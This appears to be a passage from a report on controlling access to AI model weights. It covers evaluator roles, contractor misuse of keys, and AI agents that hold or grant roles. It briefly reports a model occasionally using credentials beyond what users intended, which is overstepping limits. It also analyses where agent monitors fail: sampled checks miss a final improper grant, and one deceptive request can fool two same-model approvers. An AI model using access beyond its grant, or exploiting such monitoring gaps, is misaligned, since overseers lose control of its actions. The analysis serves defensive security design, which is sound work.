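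Meta's release of LLaMA shows how hard it is to take back weights after giving them out. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved researchers outside the company. The model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could no longer protect it by removing researchers from the approved list. Evaluators who need to inspect weights should therefore work inside the developer's systems. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments from which nobody can export files.

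They also identify the risk of "access persistence", in which an evaluator's access outlasts the agreed period. Their remedies are credentials that expire automatically, regular checks, a checklist for ending each project and a search for dormant accounts. They make the developer responsible for automatic expiry and divide most of the rest between the two organisations. In their risk table, they mark access persistence as not applicable to people who can read a model's internal components, although in the text they describe it as a problem for every kind of access. The text is more convincing, because an evaluator whose account stayed open could return months later and copy a newer checkpoint.

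A recent incident involving contractors exposed a similar weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for unassigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. A review of role members might not have found these contractors, because they were using a key rather than a role.

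**Evaluators in the example lab.** Suppose the lab invites Farah, an outside evaluator. If Ana puts her in Staff and Ben adds her to Research so that she can use its tools, she becomes eligible for WeightRead. Nobody needs to have intended this. The lab can avoid it by creating a separate Evaluator role with only the permissions that evaluations require, and adding the standing constraint

smer⟨{Evaluator, Research}, 2⟩

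Farah then can't meet R3's condition while she is an evaluator. If her work requires the weights, Cleo and Omar can approve a separate role that lets her inspect them through a restricted interface until her contract ends.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. This is a form of second approval, but it does not cover which files the reviewers may open.

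The distinction between evaluators and staff may become less clear. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap described a recent commitment to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually have. The roadmap doesn't specify whether the evaluators will have access to weights. If they do, Anthropic should count them as insiders.

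### AI agents that hold or grant roles

AI agents can hold roles through service accounts. The formal models allow a user to be an autonomous agent, so ARBAC97 doesn't prevent one from joining an administrative role. Microsoft's Entra bars agents from its most powerful roles. OpenAI and Anthropic give no general rule about agents holding roles in their descriptions of weight access, but both describe people making the decisions. OpenAI keeps "humans in the loop" when its model suggests a role, and Anthropic requires approval from a second employee.

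AI models already help with decisions similar to granting access. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and a Claude model also checks proposed changes for security weaknesses and for differences between their stated purpose and their effect. Anthropic has also used Claude to speed up the review of routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. If a lab defines its roles in code, a reviewer of that code helps decide who gets access. The lab should treat files that define roles or approval rules as sensitive and require two people to review every change to them.

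An agent can also use administrative power that nobody has assigned to it. If Cleo runs a coding agent on her computer while signed in to her account, the agent may be able to do whatever WeightAdmin permits. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 very occasionally used credentials in ways its users hadn't intended. Physical security keys give some protection because most require a person to touch them, but they help less while Cleo's session is open.

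Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks its user before it runs an unfamiliar command. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic judged this check weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Users become less careful because almost all the commands they review are harmless. An approver who sees many routine access requests faces the same problem.

Anthropic uses a separate model to look for harmful actions by Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, this model checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces. In a test, it detected 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks.

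The model examines the earlier actions in a session as well as the one that triggered the check. Suppose the system selects each action independently with a probability of 10%, and an agent makes an improper grant followed by n other actions. The chance that the model sees the grant is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

The chance is about 89% if 20 actions follow the grant, but only 10% if the grant is the agent's last action. The model raises about 10,000 flags a week. Other software filters and summarises them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. These checks may reveal a pattern of bad behaviour, but they can easily miss a single grant or find it too late.

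Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents by the end of August 2026. But its risk report that month included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the list of contents in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

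OpenAI's system is faster. Under rules it described in August 2026, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern about an agent. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour is still enough time to use an improper grant, so if a lab let an agent grant access to weights, it could delay each grant by more than an hour to give people time to stop it.

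Using one agent to check another may add little protection. Suppose the lab replaced both Cleo and Omar with agents that ran on the same model. A misleading request that deceived one would probably deceive the other, and anyone who could change the model or its instructions could control both approvals. In the earlier notation, act(Cleo) and act(Omar) would overlap, and the collusion number would fall from two to one. It could fall to zero if Dan could write a request that deceived both agents, because he would then need no insider.

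Removing access is a better task for an agent. An agent that detects unusual copying at night could take Dan out of WeightRead at once, and if it were wrong, he would lose some working time. The lab should limit the agent's can_revoke rule to WeightRead, because removing someone from Audit could make that person eligible to read the weights. Restoring Dan's access would still require Cleo and Omar.
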